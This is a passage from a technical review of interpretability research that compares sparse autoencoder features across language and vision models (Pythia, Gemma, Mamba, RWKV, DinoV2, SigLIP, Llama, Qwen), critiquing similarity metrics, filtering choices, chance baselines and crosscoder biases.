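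RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores throughout, possibly in part because RSA weights every pair of latents equally. The comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m kept 4,796 latents, which form about 11.5 million pairs. Most of these pairs presumably consist of unrelated concepts whose directions are nearly at right angles, so small errors in the SAEs' decoder directions could easily change how these pairs rank by similarity.

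A comparison of Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version at layer 12 supports this explanation. The tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the two models should arrange their concepts very similarly. SVCCA was 0.84, but RSA was only 0.25. The separately trained SAEs may therefore cause much of the low RSA between less closely related models. Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version gave a similar result at the three layers compared, with low RSA except between matching layers.

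Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25. The two Gemma models belong to the same generation, but the Pythia pair isolates the effect of size more closely because its models also share their training text. The Llama comparison is harder to interpret because its SAEs differ in design.

### Groups of related latents

Averages over thousands of latents could hide close agreement on particular subjects. To check for this, Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 list single-token keywords for subjects such as emotions and countries, then removed ambiguous ones by hand. They assigned a latent to a subject's group if one of the keywords was among its top five tokens. The table gives the scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma 1 against layer 14 of Gemma 2, with the mean SVCCA score of the shuffled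 pairings in brackets. The shuffled pairings had a mean RSA score of 0.00 for every group.

| Group | Pythia latents | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma latents | Gemma SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
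| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Month names | 32 | – | 0.76 | – | – |

All the SVCCA scores were significant except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). But SVCCA and RSA rank the groups differently by similarity. Among the Pythia groups with both scores, emotions rank first on both measures, but for the rest, a higher SVCCA score tends to go with a lower RSA score. Countries, for example, have the second-highest SVCCA score but an RSA score of only 0.10.

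Month names have by far the highest RSA score, at 0.76. This fits earlier findings that several language models arrange the months in a circle. In such a regular arrangement, it is clear which months are close together and which are far apart, so small errors in the decoder directions should not change the distance rankings.

The groups are only loosely defined. "Free" tied with "pain" as the most common keyword that emotion latents responded to in the smaller Pythia, and was the most common in the larger one, but most uses of "free" have little to do with emotion. However, no keyword accounted for more than 5 of the 24 latents in either model, so the high score doesn't come from one word repeated many times.

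The shuffled scores give a clue to how much of each space SVCCA actually compared. Suppose it had kept just one component on each side. It would then be correlating two lists of $n$ numbers, and two unrelated lists have an average absolute correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

This gives 0.05 for 228 latents and 0.16 for 24, compared with reported values of 0.05 and 0.15. All twelve shuffled SVCCA scores in the table are within 0.02 of the formula's values. Two components on each side would have given about 0.08 and 0.23.

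The SVCCA scores therefore look like correlations along a single direction in each space. If so, the score of 0.83 for emotions could arise because both models separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones along their main direction of variation, even if they arrange the emotions differently in every other way. That would be a real similarity, but a much weaker one than a shared subspace.

A second test compared each group with randomly chosen sets of latents of the same size. Every group scored significantly higher than the random sets at every layer pair. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that latents with related meanings are more alike across models than unrelated ones. But the procedure pairs a latent in one random set only with latents in the other. If the sets come from the full dictionaries, two sets of 24 out of 32,768 latents would contain only about 0.02 correct pairs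 on average, so the random sets would score low mainly because their latents are mismatched. A better comparison would use the same number of well-matched pairs from the whole dictionary, regardless of meaning. Lan and colleagues list a test of this kind as future work.

### How many latents survive the filters

The comparison excludes most latents. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the punctuation filter left 8,170 of 32,768 latents, and removing many-to-one pairs left 4,796, or 15%. Across all 55 Pythia layer pairs, an average of 13% remained (range 6% to 23%), and even the most similar layers kept no more than 21%. Across the 24 Gemma layer pairs, an average of 18% remained (range 8% to 28%).

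Filtering out certain latents can greatly change the SVCCA similarity score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Dropping latents that responded to full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping latents that responded to seven randomly chosen other tokens left the score at 0.73, so the increase came from removing the full-stop and padding latents rather than from having fewer latents.

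Removing many-to-one pairs usually had a smaller effect, raising most Pythia scores slightly and lowering a few. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, however, it raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The language models, SAEs and text were the same, so the matching alone can produce a near-zero score.

The filtered-out latents may still represent concepts that both language models share. A transformer's activation at an exclamation mark can carry information about the preceding words. Lan and colleagues give the example of one latent that activates on the mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another that activates on it in "that cat ate!" because of the eating. Correlation could pair these two latents even though they represent different concepts. If such errors are common, the punctuation filter removes bad matches, and the latents in those matches might still have correct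 partners.

The filters are also biased towards latents that respond to particular words, because they keep a pair only if both latents share a keyword among their top tokens. A latent for sarcasm or for a step in an argument may have no such word, so the scores provide little evidence about more abstract concepts.

Selecting latents only by their activations doesn't guarantee a high SVCCA or RSA score, because both measures use only the decoder directions. The matched latents score higher than shuffled ones, which is evidence that the models arrange shared concepts in at least partly similar ways. If the arrangements were unrelated, the matched latents would score no better than the shuffled ones.

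### What a low p-value can show

A weak agreement can pass the shuffling test. The Calendar group in Pythia had an RSA score of 0.09 and a p-value of 0.00. At that score, the ranking of distances in one model accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other's. The score still stands out from the shuffled pairings because the group has 126 latents, and so 7,875 distances.

Two SAEs trained on the same model provide a more useful baseline. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70m and found an average SVCCA score of only 0.38 between the same layers. By comparison, the score of 0.35 between layers of two different Pythia models looks high. The comparison is rough because these two SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, while those in the main experiment were trained on about 8 billion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,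 Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Both results suggest that a realistic upper limit on similarity can be far below 1.

### The randomised Pythia

Similar latents might come from the text instead of from anything the models learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce interpretable latents, though these tend to respond to single tokens. Lan and colleagues therefore randomised all the weights of Pythia-70m except its word embeddings, trained SAEs on the randomised model, and compared them with SAEs trained on the original.

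SVCCA and RSA were both very low, even between the same layers, and only about 1% of latent pairs remained after filtering. The dictionaries had little in common, but this did not show in how well the SAEs reconstructed their models' activations. They explained 71% of the variance on average for the randomised model and 75% for the original.

The result counts against the idea that any SAE trained on English text will find the same latents with the same geometry. The shared word embeddings make this evidence more persuasive, since they should have made the two models more alike. But part of the low score may come from the quality of the SAEs, which were trained on only 100 million tokens. Even between trained models, SAEs of this quality usually kept only 2% to 4% of pairs.

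The control also does not compare two differently randomised models with each other. Text statistics could produce similar dictionaries in two random networks, even if neither resembles a trained one. A low similarity score between them would be stronger evidence that training causes the similarity between trained models.

### How different the hosts are

Lan and colleagues conclude that varied language-model architectures share some groups of features, but they studied only transformers. Their main comparisons are between models in the same family, and they never compare a Pythia model with a Gemma model. EleutherAI trained both Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so the similarity between their dictionaries may be due to the shared data as much as to any general tendency of language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues compare transformers with Mamba models, which have a different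 architecture, and report that most features are similar.

The two models in each pair must also share a tokenizer, which may make their dictionaries more alike, especially for latents that respond to single words. Pairing latents by meaning alone would remove this restriction, but when Lan and colleagues tried it, it worked well on some examples but not consistently.

Models that don't share a vocabulary can also be compared over whole sentences. In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose to do this with Goldfish, a set of small models of identical design, each trained on a single language. The models share no parameters or vocabulary, so any agreement between them would be harder to explain by common tokens. Zhou and Salhan plan to train SAEs on each model, give the models translations of the same sentences, and correlate the latents' activations across those sentences.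 They would then match all the latents one-to-one and average the correlations over every pair, so poor matches would lower the score instead of being excluded.

Zhou and Salhan describe a study design and what they expect to find, but report no results. They expect latents for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters to appear in every language, and they expect closer agreement between related languages. Lan and colleagues, however, discard punctuation latents, among others.

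One of the planned baselines would not work as described. It shuffles the order of one model's latents before the matching step, but the best one-to-one matching has the same score in any order. Another baseline avoids this problem by shuffling the sentences, which breaks the link between each sentence and its translation. The proposed score uses only the latents' activations, so a high value would show that models of different languages respond to similar concepts, but not whether they arrange those concepts in similar ways.

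## Transformers and Mamba models

All the language models compared so far are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, its attention layers can look up stored information about every earlier token, and this store grows with the text. Mamba is a state space model, which means that each layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it once per token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, build on the recurrence

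$$h_t = \bar{A}_t\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. In earlier models of this kind the matrices were the same for every token. In Mamba they depend on the current token, so a layer can store some tokens and ignore others.

Gu and Dao point out that attention does not compress the earlier text at all, whereas the performance of a recurrent model such as Mamba is limited by how well it compresses that text. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that Mamba's state and embeddings must both grow with the vocabulary for it to recall items from its context. Mamba might therefore drop distinctions that a transformer keeps, or merge several concepts into one feature. But both kinds of model learn to predict the next token, and both add each layer's output to a residual stream,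 so researchers can train the same kind of SAE on each.

### Matching latents between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-160m with Mamba-130m. The two models have the same tokenizer, training corpus (the Pile) and width, but Mamba-130m has 24 layers and Pythia-160m has 12. Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models.

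They then ran 1 million tokens of text through the models. For each Pythia latent, they calculated its correlation with every latent in all 24 Mamba SAEs and kept the highest value. The average includes all 294,912 Pythia latents, even those with no good match, whereas Lan and colleagues discarded most latents before scoring the rest. Several Pythia latents can still have the same Mamba latent as their best match.

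The average score was 0.681. More than 55% of the Pythia latents scored above 0.7, and more than a quarter scored above 0.95. The best of about 590,000 candidates would score above zero by chance alone, so Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity. They estimated that the average for random SAEs had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. Individual neurons matched much less closely than latents, averaging 0.291.

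Matched latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. The best match for a latent in layer $l$ of Pythia was usually near layer $2l$ of Mamba.

### Separating architecture from seed

Wang and colleagues made two comparisons within a single architecture to find out how much of the mismatch comes from the difference between architectures. Replacing Mamba with a second Pythia-160m, trained from a different seed, gave an average of 0.725. Comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave 0.806.

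The Mamba comparison is 0.319 below a perfect score. Retraining the SAEs alone accounts for 0.194 of this gap, or 61%. Changing the host's seed adds 0.081, and changing its architecture adds the remaining 0.044, or 14%. The table gives the same three averages for other settings, and its last column shows how much lower Mamba scores than the second Pythia.

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Retrained SAEs | Gap |
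|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Weaker sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Hosts with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

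In every row, retraining the SAEs costs more than changing the architecture. (In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues used OpenWebText for the main experiment, so its headline averages are the ones in that row.)

The gap is still only a rough estimate of the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers to search as the second Pythia, which gives each latent more chances of a high correlation. The result also depends on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gives an average correlation of 0.74, higher than the 0.71 to 0.72 between the two Pythias, as if changing the architecture improved the match. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher average to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easier to match. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two.

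Comparing scores latent by latent avoids this problem. The comparison subtracts each Pythia latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was within 0.05 of zero for more than 60% of latents, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. So most latents match about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia, but a minority match much worse than the average difference suggests.

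The result is less clear for another recurrent design, RWKV. Pythia's latents had an average score of 0.61 against a small RWKV model. The reverse search gave 0.49, well below every score in the table, though Wang and colleagues describe the results across the three designs as consistent. They give no baseline with a second RWKV model or retrained RWKV SAEs, so the low score could reflect the architecture or less reproducible SAEs.

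### Latents with no close match

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that Mamba lacks the concept. Latents that scored close to 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex latents were often paired with latents that had a similar theme but a different activation pattern. In one pair with a correlation of 0.355, the Pythia latent responded to kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba latent to long words connected with books, videos and events. If two latents are either on or off, are equally rare, and share half of their activating tokens, their correlation is only about 0.5.

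Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity and the consistency of its examples, using the ten examples that activated it most strongly. Simpler latents tended to score higher, and most latents that scored below about 0.2 had no discernible pattern. The ratings are rough, accounting for only 29% of the variation in human ratings of complexity and 17% of the variation in human ratings of consistency.

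A latent can therefore score low because its concept is complex, because the latent is noise, or because the other model lacks the concept. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these causes, and they say they failed to identify any feature specific to one architecture. Such features may still exist. The researchers acknowledge that SAEs recover only some of a model's features and that the architectures could differ in rare, subtle ones.

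### Continuing a repeated pattern

Similar latents could still come from different computations. Wang and colleagues tested this on induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A reappears, another head finds that position and raises the probability of B.

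To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced one internal signal at a time with its value from a run on altered text and measured how much the logit for B (its score before conversion to a probability) fell. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10 points on average, while replacing the state of any other layer didn't lower it by much more than 2. Within layer 17, only the input at the token after B mattered. Each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which mixes a token's input with those of the three tokens before it. At the token after B, this mixture includes both A and B, and the layer writes the pair into its state.

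Both models therefore store A and B together and retrieve the pair later, but Mamba stores it one position further on. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Mamba could in principle store the information at B itself, and they don't know why it doesn't.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found a related difference between small transformers and Mamba models trained to look up values in a list of key–value pairs. They corrupted a key, then restored the original activations entering the second layer, one position at a time. Restoring the activation at the value's position recovered the answer in transformers but not in Mamba. In most Mamba models, only restoring it at the final query recovered the answer, because the first layer had already completed the lookup.

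Mamba failed at this task without the short convolution. The convolution moved information about the key, but it moved that information to the value in only one of the trained models, which fits the delay that Wang and colleagues observed. However, the architecture doesn't determine the mechanism. Arora and colleagues found that, on a task with tree-structured text, Mamba models without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's.

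The delay might also lower the matching scores, which compare latents on the same token. If a Mamba latent for a recent pair of words activates one token later than its Pythia counterpart, the two could have a low correlation even though they represent the same concept. Repeating the search with a one-token shift would test this.

### Jaccard overlap between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that only Mamba had learned. They ran 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia through Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m and compared one middle layer of each. Their Mamba SAE had 12,288 latents, and the public SAE they used for Pythia had 32,768.

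They recorded only whether each latent was active on each token. If $M$ is the set of tokens that activate a Mamba latent and $P$ the set that activate a Pythia latent, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

This is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. It ranges from 0, when the latents are never active together, to 1, when they are active on exactly the same tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues paired each Mamba latent with the Pythia latent that gave the highest value. They report that 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba latents (99.98%) had a best match above 0.35, their threshold for calling a latent "aligned".

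They also examined the three remaining latents. One responded to the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles and another to the slashes in web addresses. They suggest that such latents help Mamba reset its state at boundaries in a document, but they did not test this by intervening on the model.

The third latent was the basis for Nagaraj and colleagues' claim that Mamba merges unrelated formatting oddities. The examples that activated it most strongly included a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish phrase. Its Pythia partner responded to the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to put such details into a "junk drawer", while a transformer can give each its own latent.

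The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the smaller Mamba dictionary could have caused the merging. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that the merged items are too alike in kind for dictionary size to be the whole explanation. Latents with mixed meanings also occur in Transformers, since Wang and colleagues found poorly matched latents with no clear pattern in Pythia. Training a Mamba SAE with 32,768 latents would show whether the mixed latent splits into separate latents for each concept.

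### Is the 99.98% figure meaningful?

The abstract describes 99.98% of Mamba's features as clustering "toward the upper alignment boundary". Nagaraj and colleagues based their categories on the range of the best-match scores, 0.234 to 0.412, so the boundary is not independent of the scores. The 99.98% figure means that nearly all the scores were in the upper part of this narrow range. With a cutoff of 0.42 instead of 0.35, no latents would have counted as aligned.

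A maximum Jaccard similarity of 0.412 is not especially high. Even in the best-matched pair, about 59% of the tokens that activated either latent activated only one of them. For two equally rare latents that are either on or off, a Jaccard score of 0.41 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, and a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a Jaccard score of about 0.90. More than a quarter of the latents in the Wang study had correlations above 0.95, but none of the 12,288 latents here came close to a Jaccard score of 0.90.

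Differences in method could explain part of this. Nagaraj and colleagues searched only one Pythia layer, and Jaccard gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strongly active one. But one would still expect some single-token latents to match almost perfectly.

The study also has no chance baseline. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected score for two unrelated species that occur at a share $p_i$ and $p_j$ of sites. The same formula applies to latents and tokens:

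$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i\,p_j}$$

| Mamba latent active on | Pythia latent active on | Jaccard expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.38 |
| 38% | 100% | 0.38 |

Very frequent latents could therefore produce the reported scores without any shared concepts. If a Pythia latent is active on every token, its Jaccard similarity to a Mamba latent is the share of tokens on which the Mamba latent is active. If the Mamba SAE were not very sparse, with nearly all of its latents active on 35% to 41% of tokens, a single always-active Pythia latent would be enough to make 99.98% of the Mamba latents "aligned".

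There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the paper doesn't rule it out. It doesn't report $L_0$, activation frequencies or how many different Pythia latents served as partners, and it doesn't describe a filter for very frequent latents. Even a latent whose strongest examples are all web addresses could be weakly active on many other tokens.

Very rare latents are a less likely cause. Their expected score is close to zero. A latent that is active on only a few tokens can match another with a high score by chance, but such matches would scatter the scores instead of bunching them between 0.35 and 0.41. If most latents in both SAEs are rare, a score of 0.35 is far above chance and the matches are probably real.

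Nagaraj and colleagues call their categories descriptive and recommend that future work establish a baseline from random pairs. They may not need new experiments for this. Calculating a Jaccard score already requires knowing how often each latent is active, so they could use those frequencies to calculate the score expected by chance and subtract it from each pair's score, as Chung and colleagues propose for species.

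The search still found no clear case of a concept unique to Mamba, since every Mamba latent overlapped to some extent with a Pythia latent. But without activation frequencies, this overlap isn't evidence that the models share concepts. The evidence for shared concepts therefore comes mainly from the Wang study, and is strongest for simple latents that respond to particular words or tokens.

### Packing in the residual stream and in the state

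Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the two models have virtually identical latent geometries, but Jaccard similarity uses only the codes, as do Wang and colleagues' correlations. Neither study compares the angles between concepts in Mamba with those in Pythia.

The Wang study already has most of what such a comparison needs. Researchers could calculate relational similarity from its matched latents, using the second Pythia and the retrained SAEs as baselines. If the angles agreed much less between Pythia and Mamba than between the two Pythias, that would be evidence that the architectures arrange shared concepts differently.

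Some evidence suggests that the activation spaces differ in other ways. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average gradient sensitivity of about 76 for Mamba and 18 for GPT-2, so small changes to Mamba's activations affect its output more. But sensitivity also depends on the scale of the activations and on the layers that process them, so it doesn't determine the angles between concepts.

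Both comparisons also cover only the residual stream, leaving out Mamba's fixed-size state, which was the reason to expect different features. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained SAEs on the state in newer recurrent models, where each token adds a matrix to a shared store and one would expect the updates to overlap. In Mamba-2, replacing one of the model's updates with one learned by the SAE disturbed the output less than deleting the update in 88% of cases.

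Comparing how two models store concepts in their states would be harder than comparing their residual streams, because in the main model Young studied, fewer than 1% of the matrices the SAE learned had a close match when it was retrained from a different seed.

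## One dictionary trained on several networks at once

The comparisons so far trained SAEs separately and then matched their latents, and retraining the SAEs caused much of the mismatch. Joint training removes the matching step. Researchers run the same inputs through two hosts and fit a single code $z$ to both sets of activations, with a separate decoder for each host:

$$x_A \approx D_A z, \qquad x_B \approx D_B z$$

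Each latent has two decoder directions, one in each network's activation space. The networks can have different widths, and the angles between directions in $D_A$ need not match those in $D_B$. The method therefore assumes that the networks share concepts but represent them with their own sets of directions. It will produce a joint code for any two networks, so a joint code alone is not evidence that they have anything in common.

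### Three vision models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision transformers. DinoV2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third, called ViT, learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The models therefore differ more in training than in architecture.

The dictionary has 6,144 latents and uses TopK. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which read and reconstruct its final-layer activation for each patch of an image. A training step goes as follows:

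1. Pick one model at random and encode a batch of its activations with its own encoder.
2. Decode that code with all three decoders and compare each result with the corresponding model's real activations for the same images.
3. Add up the three errors and update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

With $Z^{(i)}$ for the code from model $i$ and $A^{(j)}$ for the activations of model $j$, the loss is

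$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\|A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\|_F$$

Each encoder therefore learns to produce a code that also helps reconstruct the other models' activations. After training, each model still has its own code for an image, so one can check whether the three codes agree.

The table gives the explained variance reported in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for every combination of encoder and decoder.

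| Code from | SigLIP reconstructed | DinoV2 reconstructed | ViT reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DinoV2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

A model's own code explains about twice as much of the variance in its activations as another model's code does. Thasarathan and colleagues take the positive scores between models as a sign of shared features. But a linear regression from one model's activations to another's would probably also score above zero, so that baseline is needed to tell how much the latents contribute.

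A joint dictionary can fit one network much better than another. On the diagonal, DinoV2 scored 0.77 and ViT 0.59, with the same images and the same number of latents. Separately trained SAEs also fit DinoV2 better, averaging about 0.8 for it and 0.7 for the other two models, so sharing doesn't explain the whole gap. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DinoV2's features are sparser and easier to decompose. The gap widened on photographs of faces, where DinoV2 scored 0.75 and ViT 0.45.

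### How universal the latents are

Thasarathan and colleagues first measured how evenly each latent's activations were spread over the three models. If $p_i$ is the share of a latent's activations that come from model $i$, its firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The normalized entropy of a latent's activity across the three models is 1 if the latent is active equally often in all three, $\log 2/\log 3$ (about 0.63) if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. The scores had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 latents, and another at about 0.6. Very few latents scored below 0.2. Among these, the ones specific to DinoV2 responded to converging perspective lines and tilted views, and one specific to SigLIP responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star".

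A latent can have high entropy without the models agreeing about any particular image. It could be active on 1% of patches in each model, never on the same patches, and still have an entropy of 1. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, is stricter. Of the patches that activate a latent in one model, it measures the share that activate it in all three.

Among the 1,000 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, this proportion averaged 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for ViT and 0.27 for DinoV2. Roughly 100 latents had proportions between 0.5 and 0.8. So when an important latent is active in one model, it is usually inactive in at least one other. Training pushed the three codes towards each other, but they remained quite different.

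Thasarathan and colleagues infer from DinoV2's lower average that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other. The measure can't show this, because it counts only patches where a latent is active in all three models. That count is the same for each model, so a lower proportion in one model means only that the latent is active more often there.

They also report that the most important concepts are highly universal. They measure a latent's importance by the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. Across all latents, this importance had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of patches on which the latent was active in all three models. The correlation was 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 such patches.

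Much of this correlation could come simply from how often each latent fires. If a latent fires twice as often at the same strength, its average contribution doubles and its importance quadruples. The number of patches on which it co-fires across the models also doubles, even if the co-fire proportion stays the same. Correlating importance with the proportion instead of the number would be a better test.

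### Comparison with separately trained SAEs

To test whether joint training changes what an SAE learns, Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model. They paired each separate SAE's latents one-to-one with the joint SAE's latents, using the cosine between their decoder directions in that model. The cosine was above 0.5 for 38% of joint latents in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with 0% for random directions. At most 23% of the joint latents can therefore have a match this close in all three separate SAEs, and the true figure could be much lower.

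Latents with the most agreement across models had closer matches in the SAEs trained separately on each model. For the top 1,000 latents by agreement, the average cosine similarity was 0.65 for DinoV2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The paper attributes this to a selection effect, in which joint training favours concepts that reduce the error in every model, while an ordinary SAE can learn any concept that reduces the error in its own model.

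Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched latents may be shared concepts that SAEs miss when trained separately. But they could also result from variation between training runs, which was large in Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs. Two ordinary SAEs trained on ViT might not match each other much better than 38% either. Training a second ordinary SAE on each model would settle this.

### Crosscoders and their bias towards shared latents

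The equivalent method for language models is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced for comparing layers as well as models. A crosscoder combines the activations of both hosts before it determines which latents are active:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x_A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x_B + b\big)$$

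The combined encoder produces one code for both networks, so there is no co-fire proportion to measure. In the earlier toy networks A and B, features 1 and 2 can cancel exactly in A, but the encoder would still mark both as active because they remain visible in B.

Researchers instead use the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, to judge whether it is shared:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

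A value near 1 means that the latent contributes only to host A, a value near 0 means only to host B, and a value near 0.5 means about equally to both. A latent that contributes about equally to both can still have a different direction in each. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, with an ordinary dense model. Some latents with similar lengths in the two models had exactly opposite directions.

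In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why joint training favours shared latents. The loss for two hosts is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

Suppose a latent reduces one network's error by 1 each time it is active and incurs a sparsity penalty of 0.4, for a net benefit of 0.6. A latent shared by two networks reduces both errors and incurs the penalty twice, for a net benefit of 1.2. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, a concept found in only one network must occur more than twice as often as a shared concept to be the better choice. TopK training has no sparsity penalty but still favors shared concepts, because a shared latent reduces the error in both networks.

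A crosscoder can also merge several exclusive concepts into one latent, which is then active more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, its shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often. In their comparisons of real models with fine-tuned versions, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

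The sparsity penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one network, by shrinking the latent's decoder direction for another network to zero even though that network represents the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that problems of this kind affected most of the latents that seemed exclusive to a chat-tuned model. It recommends a batch version of TopK, which discourages duplicate latents by making latents compete. The split between shared and exclusive latents therefore depends on the crosscoder's size and sparsity method as well as on the networks.

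### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) try to counter the bias with what they call a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three sets in advance. One set can reconstruct only host A, another only host B, and the third can reconstruct both. A latent in A's reserved set gets no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push it to become shared.

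A test of this method used synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Of these concepts, 51 were exclusive to the first of two simulated models and another 51 to the second. A random affine map (a linear map plus a shift) was applied to the second model's concept directions to imitate a difference in architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine above 0.8.

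The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts it labelled as exclusive. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved sets.

The test leaves out a likely cause of errors in real models. Each shared concept had exactly the same activation value in both simulated models, as a crosscoder assumes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated shared concepts that were not always active on the same inputs in both models. When the activations rarely coincided, the crosscoder represented such a concept with a separate exclusive latent for each model, so a shared concept can appear on both lists of differences.

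### Llama, Qwen and the exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 100 million pairs of tokens. Because the models split text differently, they expanded the token windows until both covered the same text, then took the activation at the last token of each window. This removes the need for a shared tokenizer, which had limited earlier comparisons between transformers. The crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. It explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

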